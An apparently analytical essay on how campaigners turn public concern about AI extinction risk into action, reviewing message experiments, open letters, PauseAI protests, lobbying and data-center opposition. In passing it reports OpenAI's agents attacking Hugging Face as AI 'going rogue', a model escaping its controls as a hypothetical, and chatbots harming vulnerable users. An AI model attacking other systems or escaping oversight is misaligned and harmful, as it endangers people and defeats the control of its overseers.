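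These scores show only how each message compares with the others on the list. One of the eighteen would come first even if none would get anyone to write to a legislator. Respondents were also predicting what would make them act, which people do poorly. In the researchers' focus groups, participants cared deeply about losing work to AI but rarely connected it with politics, and often thought it was up to them to retrain. Messages about job loss, the winning theme, may therefore lead people to retrain rather than sign a petition.

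The study also tested only three messages per theme. Mental health scored badly mainly because of one message, in which someone says that AI was a good therapist until it made them doubt what was real. Without it, the theme's average would have been about zero. Different messages on existential risk might also have scored better or worse. The researchers also had a stake in the outcome. Several work for organisations that try to influence public debate about AI, and their paper argues for the approach that scored best, which is to start with familiar harms and use the resulting pressure to get laws that also cover catastrophes.

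The director of Social Change Lab, a British group, wrote in a funding proposal on Manifund, a website where donors finance projects, that almost no research existed on how to mobilise people around AI. The director planned to test how reading about different harms affected people's intentions and their actions, such as signing a petition or joining a campaign group, but acknowledged that messages that work in an experiment may not work outside it.

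The laboratory ran its trial on 3,467 British adults and published the results in March 2026. After people read about AI's harms, the laboratory scored each harm on an index of willingness to act. Environmental harm scored 100, job losses 58, damage to relationships 38 and human extinction 14. Because the top score is exactly 100, the scores are best read as comparisons between the harms. A score of 14 does not mean that 14 percent of readers were willing to act, or that a story about extinction has no effect by itself.

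More than a quarter of the British participants went on to sign a real petition calling for AI regulation, compared with only about 3 percent in the experiment by Battiston and colleagues. Following through on AI is therefore not always as rare as it was in that experiment. The British participants had just spent time reading about harms, and their petition asked for regulation in general, but it is unclear from the two studies which difference mattered. Because the British figure combines all participants, it is also unclear whether those who read about extinction signed less often than the others.

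Extinction ranked last in both studies, which were done in different countries with different methods, so the result is hard to dismiss. The top theme differed, partly because Trippenbach and colleagues did not include the environment among their themes. The high score for environmental harm is consistent with the strong opposition to data centers in American polls. But a campaign that wins a local fight over water or electricity may only move a data center to the next county. Whether campaigns should lead with extinction anyway is a separate dispute, because a popular message can attract many people to a cause that does little about the danger.

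### Whether extinction messages change beliefs

A frame that ranks last may still have an effect. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi (2025) tested the common complaint that talk of extinction distracts people from the harm AI already does. They showed 10,800 Americans and Britons news headlines about AI's catastrophic risks, present harms or benefits. Headlines about catastrophe made people more concerned about catastrophe but no less concerned about bias, disinformation or lost jobs.

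Readers could apparently worry about both extinction and discrimination, which weakens the argument that mentioning extinction makes people less concerned about other harms from AI. But the experiments measured only concern, and people can act on far fewer problems than they can worry about. Someone who worries about both extinction and deepfakes but has one free evening a month can attend a meeting about only one of them.

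A longer and more personal argument can also raise people's estimates of the risk. Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, surveyed the audience at a March 2026 Harvard event about the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Soares, who co-wrote the book, spoke for 13 minutes. Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, then questioned him for about 35 minutes and raised objections, such as that models trained on human writing might understand human values better than earlier kinds of AI would have. The audience asked questions for another 13 minutes.

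About 180 people came, and 89 of them completed matching surveys before and after, estimating the chance that AI would cause human extinction or similarly severe and permanent disempowerment. The average estimate rose by only about six points, from 50.5 to 56.9 percent. Twenty-nine people raised their estimate, six lowered it and 54 did not change it. The median rose from 50 to 70 percent, but this exaggerates how persuasive the event was, because people chose from ranges and the median moved from the range of 40 to 60 percent into the next one up.

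The effect depended on what people had heard before. Of the fifteen who knew only a little about the subject, nine raised their estimate and none lowered it. Of the ten who called themselves experts, none raised their estimate and two lowered it. Ten people are too few to show that experts grew more doubtful, but the general pattern fits an argument that has most effect the first time someone hears it. Newcomers also gained the most confidence in their answers.

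The survey was anonymous, but it had no control group, so some people may have given a higher figure because they had just heard an author argue for one. They had also chosen to attend a talk about a book with "everyone dies" in its title. The share who agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority was 93 percent before the talk and 96 percent afterwards, compared with 70 percent of American voters in a 2023 poll that used the same wording. Since most of the audience already agreed, counting how many signed up to take action as they left would have been a better test of whether the talk led people to act than the second questionnaire was.

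Kestin and Soares asked people about the risk from AI if companies developed it "largely unimpeded by external intervention". They did not ask how far people thought governments or the public could reduce that risk, so a high answer does not show that someone saw a reason to campaign.

### Terror management theory

Trippenbach and colleagues explain the failure of extinction messages partly through terror management theory. The psychologists Jeff Greenberg, Tom Pyszczynski and Sheldon Solomon developed it in the 1980s from the work of Ernest Becker, whose book on the denial of death David Wood also cites. According to the theory, people control their fear of death by holding on to a worldview that gives life meaning, such as a religion or a nation, and to the self-esteem that comes from living up to it. It predicts that a reminder of death will make them defend both more strongly.

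In a typical experiment, some participants write about their own death and others write about something unpleasant but harmless, such as a visit to the dentist. Everyone then judges an essay that criticises their country. The theory predicts that those who wrote about death will judge the critic more harshly. Applied to AI, it predicts that a reader who learns that everyone may die will find reasons to reject the message, or will cling to beliefs that make the danger seem less threatening, perhaps that technology always works out in the end.

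Trippenbach and colleagues acknowledge that they have no direct evidence that reminders of death drive people away from the subject of AI, and that they are inferring this from other subjects. Their own results are hard to reconcile with the theory. Weapons of mass destruction also remind people of death, yet messages about them did better than messages about inequality. Focus groups kept returning to two teenagers who had killed themselves after conversations with chatbots, and searches for AI regulation rose after news of such suicides. If reminders of death simply drove people away, these stories should have done so too. Parents who read about a teenager's suicide are likely to think of their own children, which weakens the possible reply that a stranger's death is less threatening than one's own.

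Other studies count against the simple version. Headlines about catastrophe raised concern in the experiments by Hoes and Gilardi, and a third of the people surveyed at Harvard raised their estimates after an hour on the subject. One of the petitions used by Hackenburg and colleagues asked for action to stop the risk of nuclear war, and the AI's success was broadly consistent across petitions. In Many Labs 4, 21 laboratories repeated a well-known terror management experiment and did not find the effect the theory predicts.

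None of this rules out the theory for AI. The Harvard audience had chosen to attend an event about extinction, and people who avoid thinking about death probably would not have come. Trippenbach and colleagues suspect that people who work on AI safety are unusually able to hear such messages and still act. A reader might also report more concern on a survey and then avoid the subject in the following days. A good test would be to send people equally frightening messages, only some of which mentioned death, and count how many people had acted some days later.

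Trippenbach and colleagues offer another explanation, the self-reference effect, which is people's tendency to remember information better when they can relate it to themselves. They use it to explain a counterexample, *The Day After*, a 1983 television film about nuclear war that did move the public. Viewers had seen pictures of Hiroshima, and millions of people still remembered the bombing of their own cities, but nobody has memories of an AI takeover. The effect fits the high scores for jobs and children, but it doesn't easily explain the low scores for inequality and mental health, which are also part of ordinary life.

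Disbelief may be enough to explain much of the result. Most voters in The Argument's poll did not think extinction by AI was likely, so most of those who read a message about it probably did not expect it to happen. They could easily rank it below losing their job without being terrified. An average can also hide a minority for whom extinction is the most powerful message. If a thousand such people will give up their weekends, a movement might gain more from them than from a million who prefer to hear about jobs.

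### Fear, hope and the belief that action works

Frightening messages generally make people somewhat more likely to act. Melanie Tannenbaum and colleagues (2015) combined the results of 127 papers on such messages, many of them about health, and found a modest effect on attitudes, intentions and behaviour. The messages worked better when they also told people what they could do. A picture of a diseased lung, for example, can come with a helpline number for smokers to call, but warnings about superintelligence often don't tell readers what they can do.

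The climate study in 63 countries that Powdthavee and colleagues cite compared eleven approaches, including writing letters to future generations and a message of doom. The doom message was the most effective at getting people to share information on social media. But no approach made people put more effort into a tedious task that funded tree planting, and several made them do less. Fear thus helps a message spread, which may be why warnings about AI reach so many people without leading to much else.

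The Stanford Daily's *Collective climate action is driven by positive messaging, Stanford research finds* (2026) describes a more recent study of 17 approaches with 31,324 Americans. In one, participants wrote about why protecting the environment was patriotic. The newspaper credits positive messages with driving collective action. Madalina Vlasceanu, who worked on the research, says in Stanford University's *4 key facts about what motivates climate action* that one of the strongest drivers is "the belief that proposed climate solutions are effective".

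People can easily confuse this kind of hope with optimism about AI, but hoping that superintelligence will turn out well by itself gives them a reason to wait. A hopeful message should therefore be about the remedy, since people who hope that a campaign for safety testing will succeed have a reason to join it. The comparison with climate change is limited, though, because campaigners for clean energy can point to solar panels and wind farms that already work. Researchers who admit that they have no reliable way to align AI systems have less to be hopeful about, and the most they can honestly promise may be that a law or a pause would allow more time to find one.

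In one of the eight strategies Hackenburg and colleagues tested, the AI tried to convince people that action works by showing how individual actions lead to measurable results. This strategy increased petition signing, as the others did, but it was not one of the top three. People may not need much convincing that their signature counts when the conversation ends with a petition on the screen, but they might need more before joining a group that will meet every month for years.

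### Warnings that sound like fate

An expert's warning can also discourage action by making the future sound settled. In *Making AI Inevitable*, Georgetown University political scientists Fisher and Severini (2025) examine why experts disagree about whether AI will transform society. They divide the experts into "transformationalists" and "skeptics". Strong transformationalists think the change is inevitable, and weak ones think it is likely but depends on conditions, such as current trends continuing.

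Fisher and Severini argue that the disagreement is less about technology than about how history works. One of their examples is Henry Adams, a historian who noticed that coal output kept doubling and in 1904 proposed a "Law of Acceleration". He later concluded that progress would become "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 or sooner. Adams had good figures about coal. More technical knowledge would not have corrected his mistake, which was to assume that the pattern would continue and that it applied to human thought as well.

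People without technical training rely heavily on what prominent experts say, and they may trust the next warning less if they later discover that experts disagreed about the last one. In May 2023, hundreds of researchers and executives signed a one-sentence statement comparing the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. UN Secretary-General António Guterres soon urged the world to take the scientists' warnings seriously. Fisher and Severini object that he presented one side of a divided field as the view of experts in general. One signatory, the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton, has attributed the difference between optimists and pessimists to temperament and said he was "mildly depressed".

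Fisher and Severini also point out that people who think AGI is inevitable have a reason to build it first. Elon Musk explained his own choice in much the same way. A forecast can therefore motivate people who can build AI while leaving everyone else with nothing to do. Fisher and Severini analysed arguments and did not test any messages, so their account of the danger is plausible but does not measure it.

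The FrameWorks Institute, an American organisation that studies how to explain social issues to the public, advised communicators in 2026 not to present AI's course as inevitable. Granulo gave similar advice, while Dupuy wanted people to treat the catastrophe as inevitable. The evidence supports FrameWorks and Granulo more than Dupuy, because people are more willing to act when they think acting works. But a speaker who plays down a forecast to keep people hopeful may leave them with no reason to hurry.

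A conditional warning avoids both problems if the speaker says both what would make the risk high and what would lower it. "AI will probably kill everyone" could become "this risk is high if companies continue as they are, and lower if governments require them to pass safety tests". An experiment could show each version to a separate group, with the same petition underneath, and compare the number of signatures.

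The table compares the main studies. Only two of them counted signatures, and the one with a control group used petitions on other subjects.

| Study | Sample | Message | Outcome measured | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hackenburg and colleagues, first experiment | 8,000 British adults | Conversation with an AI about one of eight causes | Signing a real petition | Up 12.8 points |
| Hackenburg and colleagues, second experiment | 9,950 British adults | The same, using eight strategies | Signing a real petition | Up 19.7 points on average |
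| Trippenbach and colleagues | 1,063 Americans | 18 short messages on six AI risks | Choice of most and least compelling | Jobs first, existential risk last |
| Social Change Lab | 3,467 British adults | Accounts of different AI harms | Index of willingness to act; signing a real petition | Environment 100, extinction 14; over a quarter signed |
| Hoes and Gilardi | 10,800 Americans and Britons | Headlines about catastrophe, present harms or benefits | Concern | Catastrophe headlines raised concern about catastrophe without lowering concern about present harms |
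| Kestin and Soares | 89 people at a Harvard event | Talk, discussion and questions lasting about an hour | Estimated risk if AI development is unimpeded | Average up from 50.5 to 56.9 percent |
| Climate study described by The Stanford Daily | 31,324 Americans | 17 approaches to climate change | Collective climate action | Positive messages credited |

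## What have campaigns done to move people from concern to action?

Campaigners tried to turn alarm about technology into action long before they turned to AI. Two cases show that their success depends heavily on what alarmed people can do. In November 1983, about 100 million Americans watched *The Day After*, a television film in which nuclear missiles hit Kansas City and the survivors slowly die of radiation sickness. In the 1990s, programmers warned that many computers would fail on 1 January 2000. Their warning led to far more work than the film did, although the film is better remembered.

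### *The Day After* and the Y2K bug

Trippenbach and colleagues think the film moved people because war was within living memory. Surveys suggest that it took viewers only through the early steps toward action. William Adams and colleagues at George Washington University polled Americans before and after the broadcast and found that opinions about arms policy hardly changed. But the psychologists Janet Schofield and Mark Pavelchak found that viewers thought about nuclear war more and were more willing to say they would do something to prevent it.

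If memories of war made people react more strongly to *The Day After*, viewers who had lived through the Second World War should have reacted more strongly than their grandchildren, but we can't tell from the size of the audience whether they did. The film also cannot have caused the June 1982 march against nuclear weapons in New York, which drew close to a million people, or the House of Representatives' resolution for a nuclear freeze, which passed six months before the broadcast.

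Ronald Reagan may have been the most important viewer of *The Day After*, a 1983 television film about nuclear war. He watched it at Camp David a month before it aired and wrote in his diary that it left him "greatly depressed", but the same entry also called for a strong deterrent. Four years later, he signed a treaty with the Soviet Union that abolished a whole class of missiles. Mikhail Gorbachev's rise to power in 1985 explains the treaty at least as well as the film does, though the film's admirers like to connect the two.

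The Y2K computer problem arose because many older programs stored only the last two digits of the year, so they would treat 2000 as 1900. The forecast had an exact date, and anyone could check it by setting a test machine's clock forward. Programmers knew how to make the repairs, and each owner would bear the losses from its own faulty machines. Suppose a bank could either spend $1 million on repairs or face a 50% chance of losing $10 million. It should pay for the repairs whatever other banks do, so Olson's problem hardly arises. American regulators made listed companies disclose how ready they were, and companies feared lawsuits so much that Congress passed a law in 1999 to limit them. The US Commerce Department estimated that the country spent about $100 billion on the problem.

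Very few computer systems failed on 1 January 2000. Some people decided that the Y2K warning had been a hoax, and they had some evidence, because countries that spent much less on repairs, such as Italy, also had few failures. Nobody knows how much of the work was necessary, but people did it without a mass movement. Most of the public sensibly did nothing, because the owners of the computers were dealing with the problem.

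Superintelligence has almost none of these features. Forecasters disagree about the date, nobody can test for the failure by setting a clock forward, and researchers do not know how to fix the problem. If a company built a system that killed everyone, most of the loss would fall on the eight billion people outside the company.

### Letters from experts

Open letters mainly affect what people believe, because readers who cannot judge the technical arguments can still see who signed. They may also reduce pluralistic ignorance among experts by showing researchers who thought they were alone in worrying that others share their concern.

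In March 2023, the Future of Life Institute published a letter asking AI laboratories for a six-month pause in training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model. More than 30,000 people signed it, but no laboratory paused. Elon Musk signed it the same month he incorporated his own AI company, xAI.

The one-sentence statement about extinction that followed in May contained no request that specific, but officials responded to it quickly. Rishi Sunak, then the British prime minister, said his government was looking at it very carefully, and in November he hosted an international summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park. The statement probably helped, but it was not the only cause. GPT-4 had come out that spring, and Sunak had met the heads of the leading companies a few days before the statement appeared.

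In October 2025, the institute invited the public to join experts in calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agreed it was safe and the public wanted it. More than 100,000 people signed, which is a lot for a petition about AI but far fewer than the 6.8 million signatures that Battiston and colleagues projected for the United States alone if everyone there saw a petition.

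Pro-human campaigners then tried to reach people through organisations they already belonged to. The endorsers of *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026) include the American Federation of Teachers, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA, the Congress of Christian Leaders and Parents RISE!, alongside PauseAI, ControlAI and the Future of Life Institute. Unions have members, meetings and staff who know how to contact legislators, and a teacher who would never look for an AI campaign might act if her union asked her to. But an endorsement alone does not show that any members have heard of the declaration.

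In "Pacing the Frontier", the letter of 28 July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately slowing automated AI development. By September, nearly 1,400 had signed, according to *Enact AI Regulations Now!!*, a petition on Resistbot, a service that sends people's messages to their representatives. The employees were trying to solve the collective action problem among laboratories described earlier.

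Several of their bosses soon took a similar position. Dario Amodei called for a slowdown in September, and Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis and Musk backed him, according to Axios's *AI leaders beg* (2026). The letter may have made this easier, but it is impossible to tell how much it contributed, because OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face in July and Amodei spoke within days of a resignation that had brought news coverage of extinction. Washington has not agreed to the plan. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, dismissed the legislation Amodei outlined in November as "regulatory capture", meaning rules that serve the companies they are supposed to restrain.

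### A scenario and a book

*AI 2027*, which Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues published in April 2025, makes the danger feel less distant by telling it as a story. Month by month, a fictional company automates its own research until its AI is far more capable than its staff. In one ending, the company keeps racing and the AI eventually kills everyone, and in the other, the company slows down and people survive. *AI 2027* is therefore a conditional warning, but a small committee of executives and officials makes the decisive choice. A reader who works in the White House can imagine taking part in that decision, but most readers can only hope that the committee chooses well.

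Vice-President J. D. Vance read the scenario. Nate Soares, who runs the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI, formerly the Singularity Institute), discusses an interview Vance gave shortly afterward in MIRI's *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger*. The interviewer asked whether the United States could pause if AI seemed to be getting out of control, and Vance said he did not know, because China might not pause too. Some of Soares's friends thought this showed that Vance was set on racing, but Soares was encouraged because Vance was no longer treating AI as just another industry at the mercy of regulators. Both could be right, since the scenario may have changed what Vance thought about without changing what he wanted to do.

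Soares and Yudkowsky's *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* came out in September 2025 and reached number seven on one New York Times bestseller list and number eight on another, according to the forum post *IABIED is on the NYT bestseller list*. Buying a book about extinction is a small action, and it may be the last one a reader takes. MIRI had planned for this, and in *"If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies" release day!* (2025) it published discussion questions, offered to support reading groups, perhaps with free copies, and suggested ways to help. Unlike someone reading alone, people in a reading group can see that others take the danger seriously. This was a considerable change for MIRI, whose founder had once wanted most of the public to keep quiet about the Singularity.

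### The Coxon warning

One resignation reached far more people than any of the letters. On 8 September 2026, Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher who had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic, announced on X that he was leaving Anthropic. He wrote that AI's developers "earnestly believe" it could wipe out humanity before the decade ends, and accused both companies of gambling with people's lives. Vennavally-Rao (2026) reports in *‘Really scary’* that the post had nearly 160 million views within two days. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was right to worry, and put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10 percent. Geoffrey Hinton told the BBC that he would not call this estimate unreasonable, but that nobody really knows how to make a sensible one.

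Coxon's warning was not new, but Garfinkle (2026) argues in *The AI apocalypse warning that finally went mainstream* that people were finally scared enough to believe it. Forlini (2026), in *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims that AI could kill us all*, points to growing worries about jobs and data centers, and to the attack on Hugging Face, which had given people a concrete example of AI going rogue.

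Forlini's main complaint is that Coxon left his audience with nothing to do. He named no law to support, no project to shut down and no executive who ought to resign. One of Forlini's friends, an arts reporter, asked her what to do about the impending apocalypse, and Forlini thought everyone should be asking the same question. In the terms used earlier, Coxon increased belief, worry and salience but did little to increase efficacy.

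The people Vennavally-Rao interviewed in Toronto had the same difficulty. An art student found the warning "really scary" and hoped that governments would step in. Mark Daley, the chief AI officer at Western University, doubted the 10 percent figure but also wanted regulation, and he was looking to citizens like the student to start asking for it.

Two days after Coxon's post, someone named Mariah started the Resistbot petition, which cites his warning and asks Congress to regulate AI development. By late September it had 1,604 signatures, or about one for every 100,000 views of the post. This ratio understates how willing people were to sign, because many views came from the same people and few of them would have come across the petition. But it does show how few people in a large audience reach any particular opportunity to act.

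PauseAI UK did much better. *Extinction fear boost for Pause AI* (Foot, 2026) reports that tens of thousands of people signed up to its campaign within days. The group already had a name, a website and a simple demand that companies not develop the next generation of AI. Social Change Lab had predicted something like this a year earlier in *Where is the AI safety movement?*, published by Waging Nonviolence. Social Change Lab lists five things a movement needs: grievances, a trigger event, leaders with a story to tell, resources and political opportunities. It argues that a trigger event mostly amplifies movements that already exist. AI had not had a trigger event in 2025, but by September 2026 the Hugging Face attack and Coxon had frightened people, who could join PauseAI because it already existed.

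### PauseAI and its protests

PauseAI, founded in May 2023, wants a global pause in the development of the most advanced models. It says that by 2025 it had over 600 members and chapters in 13 countries. Protests are meant to help people take the last steps from concern to action by giving them a date and a place to act. They also let bystanders see that others are worried.

The table gives attendance at several protests about AI. The November figure and the description of the December crowd come from *Extinction Rebellion Targets Downing Street Over AI* (Mills, 2026).

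| Date | Protest | People |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | First PauseAI UK protest, outside Google DeepMind in London | 2 |
| 28 February 2026 | March past AI companies' offices in London | About 300 |
| 17 September 2026 | "Stop the AI Race" rally in San Francisco | About 24 |
| 20 October 2026 | Rally outside OpenAI in San Francisco | About 24 |
| 21 November 2026 | PauseAI rally for a moratorium | About 1,000 |
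| 5 December 2026 | "March Against the Machines" in London | Hundreds |

In February, PauseAI (2026) called the London march the largest protest ever held specifically about AI. The November crowd was about three times as large, which is fast growth from a very low level. Even if "tens of thousands" of new supporters means only 20,000, and everyone at the November rally was one of them, at most one in twenty new supporters attended.

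The two small rallies in San Francisco are more surprising, because so many people in the city know about AI. *'Stop the AI Race' rally outside Dreamforce in San Francisco* (Torrez, 2026) reports about two dozen protesters nine days after Coxon's post. KQED's *'Freeze AI Now'* (2026) describes the October rally as part of a walkout in 50 American cities and campuses. Irreplaceable, a group that climate activists, civil rights leaders and labour unions had launched in August, organised it. If every location had drawn as few people as San Francisco, about 1,200 would have taken part nationwide, though some may have drawn many more.

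PauseAI UK has imagined how protests might eventually force a government to act. In one scenario in *One year of PauseAI UK*, they double in size every seven months until a million people march in Westminster and the prime minister has to open negotiations for a global pause. Starting with the 300 people of February 2026, the size of a protest after *m* months would be

300 × 2^(*m*/7)

The formula predicts a crowd of a million after about 82 months, at the end of 2032. The November rally was larger than the roughly 700 people it predicts for that month. But Lifland and colleagues expect AI to automate AI research in 2027, when the formula predicts crowds of only one or two thousand. If the forecasts that bring people to these protests are right, the protests are growing too slowly for this plan to work.

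PauseAI's *The difficult psychology of existential risk* sets out why, in the organisation's view, more people don't join: they find the danger from AI awkward to mention, implausible, technically confusing and difficult to do anything about. People fear ridicule, and some laughed when the subject first came up at the White House. They also expect life to go on as normal. On 11 September 2001, for example, survivors of the attack on the World Trade Center waited an average of six minutes before leaving, and around a thousand of them stopped to shut down their computers or finish other office tasks. Those who come to believe in the danger may feel as if they have been told they have cancer and can do nothing about it.

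PauseAI tries to move people to act by listing things they can do, such as writing a letter, donating or going to a protest. It says these actions "have a real impact" but does not show that they do. It also treats most disbelief in the danger as a way of avoiding pain, although it admits that every earlier prediction of the end of the world has been wrong. Someone who doubts the danger for that reason may be mistaken without being in denial.

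Walsroder Zeitung's *PauseAI* (2026), a German newspaper report, profiles Benjamin Schmidt, who gave up a doctorate in bioinformatics to campaign. As a computer science student ten or twelve years ago, he thought superintelligence was possible but at least fifty years away. He also assumed that nobody would be foolish enough to build a machine they could not control, and that other people would deal with it if somebody did. He began campaigning after ChatGPT and AlphaFold 3, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of biological molecules, convinced him that superintelligence was close, and he noticed that hardly anyone else was dealing with it. Millions of people saw the same technology and did not act, so giving up the beliefs that superintelligence is distant and that others will deal with it may be necessary for some activists without being enough for most people.

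### Persuading legislators

A campaign can also appeal directly to people with power rather than to the wider public. ControlAI, a team of three working mainly in Britain, persuaded more than a hundred members of parliament and peers from different parties to publicly support binding rules for the most powerful AI. Public support matters because politicians may suffer from pluralistic ignorance too. Soares has met members of Congress who praised his book in private but would not endorse it, and he once had dinner with an elected official who was more worried about superintelligence than the campaigners at the table were willing to sound.

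Even after politicians add their names to a list, several steps remain before a law is passed, and Britain's long-promised AI bill has stalled. On 15 September 2026, Louise Haigh, the prime minister's deputy, told a trade union conference that the government needed to "heed the warnings" of people developing the technology. PauseAI UK was protesting outside Downing Street the same day. But Haigh was speaking in Brighton and responding to warnings from inside the industry that had already filled the news for a week, so the timing doesn't show that the protest influenced her.

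PauseAI volunteers lobby legislators as well. *Reflections on PauseCon 2026*, an account of a PauseAI conference, describes training sessions followed by meetings with representatives, and local organisers who kept going back to the same offices. This helps with persistence, which most one-day protests don't affect. Volunteers were among those who contacted US senators in 2025 about a plan to stop states from regulating AI for ten years. The Senate removed it by 99 votes to 1. PauseAI lists this among its achievements, but forty state attorneys general and many Republican governors had also objected. Given the 98-vote margin, the plan would almost certainly have failed without the volunteers.

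Several American states have passed laws on the most advanced AI. California's 2025 law requires the leading developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks and to report serious safety incidents. New York followed that December, and in July 2026 Illinois became the first state to require yearly independent audits. All three laws allow companies to keep building more powerful systems.

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September 2026, would outlaw superintelligence and systems with certain "precursor" traits, pause advanced AI development and create a federal Department of Artificial Intelligence. It has not become law. Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (2026) reports that Casar has since made a narrower ban, on AI that builds better AI, a priority for the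 next Congress. Even a bill with little chance of passing can help a campaign, because people like Forlini's friend, the retired teacher who had no idea what to do about AI, can ask their representatives to vote for it.

### Why data centers draw crowds

Opposition to data centers has grown much faster than any campaign about superintelligence. More than 800 community groups in 49 states were fighting projects by mid-2026, and the number of groups had more than doubled in the first three months of the year. Opponents stalled over $156 billion of planned construction in 2025 and blocked or delayed another $130 billion in the first quarter of 2026. In one small Pennsylvania town, more than 1,800 people signed a petition against a data center, and the project did not go ahead. Mariah's petition to Congress collected fewer signatures nationwide in the weeks after Coxon's warning.

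The dollar figures may overstate what campaigns have achieved, because a delayed project may still go ahead. Data Center Watch, which tracks these disputes, counted $64 billion of projects blocked or delayed between May 2024 and March 2025, but only $18 billion of that was blocked. A developer may also give up because it cannot get enough electricity, and local opponents may then claim credit for the cancellation.

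People may turn out for fights over data centers because a data center is nearby, it is a visible target, and somebody has to decide whether to allow it. The San Francisco rallies give a rough idea of what happens when there is a nearby, visible target but no local decision to influence. OpenAI's office is in a city of 800,000 people, and anyone can protest outside it. But no local official was about to vote on whether OpenAI could train its next model, and about two dozen people came. In a planning dispute, residents know the date of the meeting, the names of the councillors and the result they want, and a few hundred residents may be a large share of the councillors' voters.

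The comparison is imperfect because people who oppose a data center expect it to affect them personally, through higher electricity bills, water use and noise, while people who campaign against extinction at OpenAI's office do so on behalf of everybody. Residents also already know one another, so they are easier to recruit and find it harder not to take part. Having a decision to influence probably matters a great deal, but so does having a personal stake in it.

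A campaign about superintelligence could borrow some of the advantages of a local fight. It could give people a date to act by, such as the vote on a particular bill, and a place to go, such as a legislator's office. The small scale of a local fight is harder to copy.

### Whether to lead with extinction

Campaigners disagree about how to use this local activism. Trippenbach and colleagues would start with jobs and children and build up to laws to prevent catastrophe. AI Now, a research institute that studies the power of technology companies, takes a similar view for its own reasons. Its co-director Amba Kak says AI has to matter to people as something that affects their material lives, not as "this abstract tech thing over there".

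The plan depends on laws made for one purpose being useful for another, which has some precedent. Molly Russell, a British teenager, killed herself in 2017 after seeing a lot of self-harm content on social media. Her father's campaign helped bring about the Online Safety Act, which gave a regulator broad powers over online platforms, and the government has since extended it to AI chatbots. Independent testing and compulsory accident reports could similarly serve two purposes, protecting children from a harmful chatbot and revealing that a model was escaping its controls. But a rule that keeps teenagers off a chatbot would not stop a company from training a more powerful model that it never releases. Campaigns about nearer harms will lead to laws that help with the larger danger only if campaigners choose their demands with that danger in mind.

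One PauseAI campaigner tried this approach for about a year and gave it up. He had expected people who joined for other reasons to start worrying about extinction, much as people who become vegan for the sake of the environment often come to care about animals. But recruiting them was harder than he expected. A Facebook group called Artists Against Generative AI, with 80,000 members, shared PauseAI's material, but he recalls that nobody took it up. Media campaigns about copyright got little attention. He now thinks PauseAI should emphasize extinction in everything it does, even when the immediate subject is something else, such as Google DeepMind breaking a promise about safety. One group's experience is not conclusive, and artists who hate AI for copying their work may have wanted only a campaign about copying.

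Soares argues that hiding the real concern also makes campaigners less convincing. His main example is SB 1047, a California bill that more or less required AI companies to file yearly safety reports. The governor vetoed it in 2024. Soares had advised its drafters to say openly that AI threatened everyone's life and to give the law real force. He thinks politicians saw the bill as an attempt to burden a normal industry, because nobody who expected everyone to die would respond by asking for annual reports. A friend who helped write the bill concluded instead that a slightly weaker version might have passed. Soares admits that the veto fits both explanations.

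Later events provide a little evidence. California passed its weaker law the next year, as the friend would have predicted, while the bill to ban superintelligence, which is the kind Soares recommended, has not passed. But Soares could fairly reply that a law requiring reports would never have prevented what he fears, and that senators were not proposing such bans when he wrote.

His other evidence comes from the people he asked to praise his book. Of seven national security professionals, five gave strong praise, one gave a qualified statement and one had no time. These endorsements are impressive, but he points out that most of the elected officials and AI workers he approached declined to comment. The friend was surprised by the endorsements but noted that courage working in 2025 does not mean it would have worked in 2023. The endorsements also show only that a blunt message can win over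 experienced officials who read a whole book. The message tests in the last section, where extinction came last, measured what moves members of the public who read a few sentences.

Protest turnout does not clearly favour either side. Pull The Plug's *Let People Control AI*, the call for the December march in London, focused on misinformation, surveillance, copyright and the environment, and invited any organisation concerned about AI. The climate group Extinction Rebellion helped to organise the march. The message tests suggest this cause should have been more popular, but PauseAI's rally for a moratorium had drawn at least as many people two weeks earlier. PauseAI had just gained tens of thousands of supporters from a warning about extinction, so it had more people to invite. A rally of a thousand also needs only the few people who care most, and message tests measure what appeals to an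 average person.

Talking about extinction may also put some people off. *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans* (Marcus, 2026) argues that constant attention to the end of the world has made it harder to deal with the harm AI already does. *AI might "kill us all." That's still a savvy sales pitch* (Serazio, 2026) argues that such warnings also advertise the technology's power. People who agree with these arguments could still support independent testing or an audit law, but are unlikely to join an organisation that asks them to believe first that AI threatens extinction.

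The two sides are partly aiming at different people. A handful of officials who understand the danger can write a good law, which is why ControlAI and Soares speak to them bluntly. Those officials will need voters behind them when companies try to weaken the law, and most voters care more about their jobs and children. The dispute depends on whether those voters would also defend a limit on superintelligence. Someone could test this by taking a petition against superintelligence to the 1,800 people who signed the one in Pennsylvania and to a similar number of people in a town with no data center to oppose.
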